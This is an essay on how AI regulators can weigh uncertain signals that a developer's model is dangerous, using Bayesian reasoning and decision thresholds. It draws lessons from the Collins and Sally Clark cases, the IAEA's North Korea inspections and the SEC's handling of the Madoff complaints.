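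Courts have made serious mistakes by treating related facts as independent. In 1964 a Los Angeles prosecutor multiplied the supposed frequencies of a beard, a moustache, a blonde ponytail, a yellow convertible and other features to argue that only one couple in 12 million would match the description of two robbers. The jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins. California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict, partly because men with beards often have moustaches. In Britain, a paediatrician put the chance of a cot death in a family like Sally Clark's at 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. But a genetic or environmental cause could affect both children. A jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later cleared her.

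Pieces of evidence about AI models can similarly share a cause. Two probes that use the same model as a grader will both repeat its errors, two newspapers may rely on the same leaker, and one incident may appear twice in a database, as the German wiki case did in the OECD's.

The signals also have to be evidence for the same suspicion. If the official had suspected a dangerous propensity instead, the compute anomaly would have had a ratio of about 1, and the answer would have been 20%.

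The starting probability matters as much as the signals. The same three signals would raise the probability to 1.8% if one model in 1,000 had the hidden ability, and to 67% if one in ten had it. When the danger is rare, most alarms will be false even if the evidence looks impressive.

Officials can also mislead themselves by searching widely. If they check 20 unrelated kinds of signal, and each appears for 10% of harmless companies, a harmless company has about a one-in-three chance of showing at least three. Officials can correct for this by also counting the signals that did not appear. For example, if a dangerous model would make reports from victims somewhat more likely, the absence of such reports might have a ratio of 0.8, which would lower the 27% to 23%.

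Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for AI signals, so the answer in the example is less precise than it looks. Halving all three ratios would lower it to 4%, and doubling them would raise it to 75%. The calculation is still useful because it makes officials state their assumptions and shows which ones are worth checking. In this case, a phone call to the tipster could change the answer more than another month of studying electricity bills.

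### How sure is sure enough

Whether 27% is enough depends on what the regulator wants to do. Let p be the probability of danger, F the cost of acting against a harmless model and M the cost of failing to act against a dangerous one. Acting is better on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

act when p > F / (F + M)

Philosophers and lawyers have long used the same reasoning for verdicts. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that judges should minimise the expected "justice costs" of their decisions, which gives them a threshold for finding somebody guilty. A regulator needs a separate threshold for each step, because the costs differ. These figures are also invented:

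| Step | Cost if the model is harmless | Cost of not acting if it is dangerous | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | $1 million | $19 million | 5% |
| Access to the model | $10 million | $40 million | 20% |
| Withdrawal from sale | $600 million | $400 million | 60% |

At 27%, the regulator should demand documents and access to the model but leave it on sale, while at 8% it should demand only documents. In this example, whether the regulator should demand access depends on where an anonymous tipster got their information.

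Officials who don't withdraw a model today can still do so later, so they risk only the harm it might do before they know more. That risk is usually modest if the company can answer a letter within two weeks. If an attack seemed imminent and might do $10 billion of damage, the threshold for withdrawal would fall to about 6%, so 27% would be more than enough. Withdrawing a model on weak evidence is therefore a mistake mainly when officials have time to question the company first.

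The formula leaves out what a step might reveal. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, treats legal proceedings as a series of decisions about whether to stop or pay for more information. His later article, *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, finds that the best rule for the early stages differs in kind from the best rule for final liability. A request that would settle the question may be worth sending at a probability of 3%, but a request that every company would answer the same way is not worth sending even at 27%. Kaplow also counts the effects on everybody else, since the prospect of an investigation deters harmful conduct but also discourages some useful conduct, such as a company testing its own models.

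Catastrophic risks cause a more basic difficulty. If failing to withdraw a dangerous model could cost $1 trillion, the table's threshold for withdrawal would fall to 0.06%. That is far below the official's starting estimate of 2%, so applying the formula would mean withdrawing the model, and every other model like it, before any signal arrived. Some people would accept that conclusion, but it supports a rule for all developers, such as standing access or a general pause, because it does not depend on evidence about this one. To single out a company, a regulator should also be able to show that the evidence has made danger much more likely there than elsewhere.

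### The North Korean inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had to combine uncertain evidence of this kind about North Korea in 1992. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month, it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, a material used in bombs, on a single occasion in 1990.

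IAEA inspectors sampled North Korea's declared plutonium and the radioactive waste left over from separating plutonium. Hans Blix, who led the agency, told the UN Security Council that the two were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The samples also suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. But inspectors could not tell from them whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and Blix noted that countries often make mistakes in their declarations and clear them up later.

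The other evidence came from satellite images supplied by another government, which North Korea identified as the United States. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the separation plant and saw one storey containing some military equipment. Images taken during the building's construction later revealed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. Further images showed a second site being covered with earth and planted with trees, and the road to it being removed. The site's layout resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the agency knew.

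Bad record-keeping could be behind the sample results, and an army might build a basement for ordinary reasons. The two together are much harder to explain innocently, because a laboratory error would not account for a buried building. The images came from a hostile government that chose which ones to share, so the agency could not have relied on them alone. But its own samples had already given it a reason to look for missing waste, which is hard to hide because there is so much of it. Blix put the volume at about 200 cubic metres for every kilogram of plutonium. The agency was also willing to drop a suspicion, as it did in September when its officials visited another suspected site and ruled it out.

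The IAEA started with the least intrusive request. At a meeting that ended on 1 December, it asked to revisit the building and see the second site under an earlier invitation from North Korea's atomic energy minister. When no agreement followed, it sent senior officials to Pyongyang in January and then another inspection team. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, the first it had sought at an undeclared site. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency could carry one out if it considered the information from North Korea "not adequate" for its work. It did not have to allege that North Korea was hiding plutonium. Europe's AI Act similarly lets the AI Office examine a model when a developer's answers are insufficient.

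North Korea refused. Later that month the agency's governing board, made up of member states, viewed the satellite images in a closed session and backed the request. A participant, in a recollection published by the American government laboratory PNNL, says the pictures of the covered site were enough to persuade the board. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the board reported the country to the Security Council.

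The evidence justified the inspection, but the inspectors still did not get in. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply that May, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). A year later, North Korea was unloading fuel rods that the inspectors needed to reconstruct the reactor's history, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that the chance to do so would be lost within days. An AI regulator can use courts and fines to enforce its demands against a company, but evidence can still disappear in the meantime. When outside investigators wanted to test the main model behind the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had already withdrawn it.

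### What a refusal shows

North Korea's refusal did not prove that it was hiding something, because it gave reasons that an innocent country might also have given. It said that the sites were military, that the intelligence was fabricated and that an inspection would legitimise American spying while American and South Korean forces were holding exercises nearby.

A refusal is evidence of danger only if companies with a dangerous model refuse more often than companies without one. Suppose that 90% of companies with a dangerous model would refuse a certain request, and 30% of the others would. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise the probability in the earlier example from 27% to 52%. If 80% of companies without a dangerous model would also refuse, because their lawyers routinely object to requests, the probability would rise only to 29%.

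The regulator can affect these figures through what it asks for. Blix told North Korea that the agency was interested only in the spaces under the building's floor, and offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets. An innocent government had less reason to refuse that than an unlimited search. Similarly, an AI company might have good reasons not to hand over a copy of its model's weights. It would have fewer reasons to stop an official from reading six named transcripts at the company's offices, so refusing that request would be more suspicious.

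Officials should also avoid treating a repeated refusal as new evidence each time. North Korea repeatedly turned down the inspectors between January and March, mostly on the same grounds, so its later refusals added little evidence. A company that challenges a demand in court may also have a valid objection, as Media Matters probably did when it challenged the FTC's demand.

The IAEA's board found that North Korea had broken its duty to cooperate and that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that North Korea had diverted any. An AI regulator could similarly fine a company for refusing a lawful demand and announce that it cannot confirm the company's account, without calling the model dangerous. If the law required developers to prove that a model was safe before release, as it does for medicines, that inability to confirm the company's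 account would be enough to block the release. Under laws that require evidence of a breach or a serious concern, it would justify only further investigation.

### The Madoff complaints

Cooperation can also mislead officials. Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York financier, sat with examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for hours at a time and told them stories about the industry. He was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones, and it lasted until he confessed in December 2008.

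An outsider had worked out years earlier that something was wrong. *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (Markopolos, 2009) describes how colleagues at an investment company asked Markopolos, in late 1999 or early 2000, to copy Madoff's strategy. Madoff claimed to hold a basket of large American shares and to limit his losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Markopolos needed less than four hours to conclude that Madoff's claims could not be true. Madoff had reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the main share index had fallen in 28. His returns had a correlation of 6% with that index, when Markopolos would have expected 30% to 60%. Too few of the relevant options also existed for a fund of that size.

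The first two findings overlap, because both come from the same list of monthly returns. The shortage of options is more independent, because those figures came from an exchange. Markopolos could not tell whether Madoff was inventing the returns or earning them illegally by trading ahead of his customers' orders. But either would have been fraud, so the SEC did not need to know which it was before investigating.

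Markopolos gave the analysis to the SEC's Boston office in May 2000 and sent further versions over the following years. In the 2005 version he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the SEC's inspector general told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and knew about two press articles that also gave warning. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations and missed the fraud each time.

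In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-368* (2009), Kotz said of the complaints that "nobody kind of counted it up". The six complaints were not independent signals, because several relied on the same implausible returns. But a 2006 letter alleged that Madoff had mixed a client's fortune with his firm's money, which nobody could have worked out from published figures. Together, the complaints justified checking with a third party whether Madoff's trades existed.

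The SEC nearly checked Madoff's claims against independent records several times. In one examination, staff drafted a letter requesting independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. In another, a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use replied that his account showed no activity for the period, and the official who received the reply did not follow it up. The records would have been decisive. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that one account supposedly held $2.5 billion of shares in January 2005, but the clearing house's records showed that Madoff held less than $18 million of them.

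One such check provides stronger evidence than many more complaints. In the invented AI example, a check with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the probability from 27% to 97%. The best use of weak signals is therefore to decide which strong check to make. For an AI company, the check might be to compare its account of an incident with a cloud provider's logs.

The SEC's staff also judged Markopolos rather than his evidence. Kotz told the senators that they discounted him because he was not an insider and had mentioned a reward. But he could have earned a reward only for exposing illegal trading ahead of customers, which his complaint rated as the less likely explanation. Officials may be used to hearing from insiders. Markopolos was one of only two definite outsiders among the 30 whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied. But an outsider's honesty matters much less when the evidence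 is a calculation from public data, because officials can repeat the calculation.

The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe* reports that Markopolos told Congress the SEC could have stopped the fraud in 2000 at under $7 billion. It put the potential losses by the end at $50 billion. If a proper check had cost $1 million and would have prevented the other $43 billion in losses, it would have been worthwhile even if the chance of fraud was only about 1 in 43,000. But the SEC could not have known those figures in advance, and it receives thousands of tips a year. Kotz also judged the complaints knowing that they were right, and did not estimate how many equally detailed complaints concern honest people. Even so, writing to a clearing house takes little enough effort that the SEC could do it for many tips that turn out to be wrong.

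The failed investigations made matters worse, because Madoff cited them to reassure nervous investors. One sophisticated investor had read Markopolos's complaint and concluded from the SEC's inaction that Madoff must be honest.

### Who should do the weighing

The SEC's Boston office found the 2005 complaint impressive and passed it to New York, where Madoff was based. The New York staff were sceptical of it almost from the start. Two SEC teams had earlier examined Madoff at the same time, unaware of each other until Madoff told one of them. The agency had a database for examinations, but staff often failed to enter their own cases or check for other people's.

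AI regulators could repeat this mistake on a larger scale, because different authorities hold different evidence. California's emergency office receives incident reports, the AI Office receives compute notifications, and the FTC has demanded marketing materials. A company might look only slightly worrying to each of them. Confidentiality rules may prevent them from exchanging whole files, but they could at least tell one another which models concern them.

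One team within each authority should keep a single file on each developer and record where every signal came from, so that nobody counts the same leak twice. The team needs people who understand the evidence. Kotz was considering recommending that someone experienced in the subject review a tip before the SEC drops it, and that staff interview the source of any credible complaint in depth. It would also help if analysts judged each signal before seeing the others, because a person who already believes that a company is guilty, or that its founder is above suspicion, tends to interpret other evidence to fit that belief.

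The people who gather the evidence should not have the final say on drastic steps. At the IAEA, technical staff analysed the samples and images, and the board saw the evidence and decided how to respond. For AI in Europe, the scientific panel could assess the technical evidence and give its reasons in an alert, while the Commission could make the decision and answer for it in court. Someone should be assigned to argue for the innocent explanation before any order to withdraw a model.

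Regulators also need to record decisions not to act. Kotz's draft recommendations would have required the SEC to note why it had not acted on a tip and who made that decision. With that record, an official who received a new complaint about Madoff could have checked whether the reasons for dismissing the last one still held.
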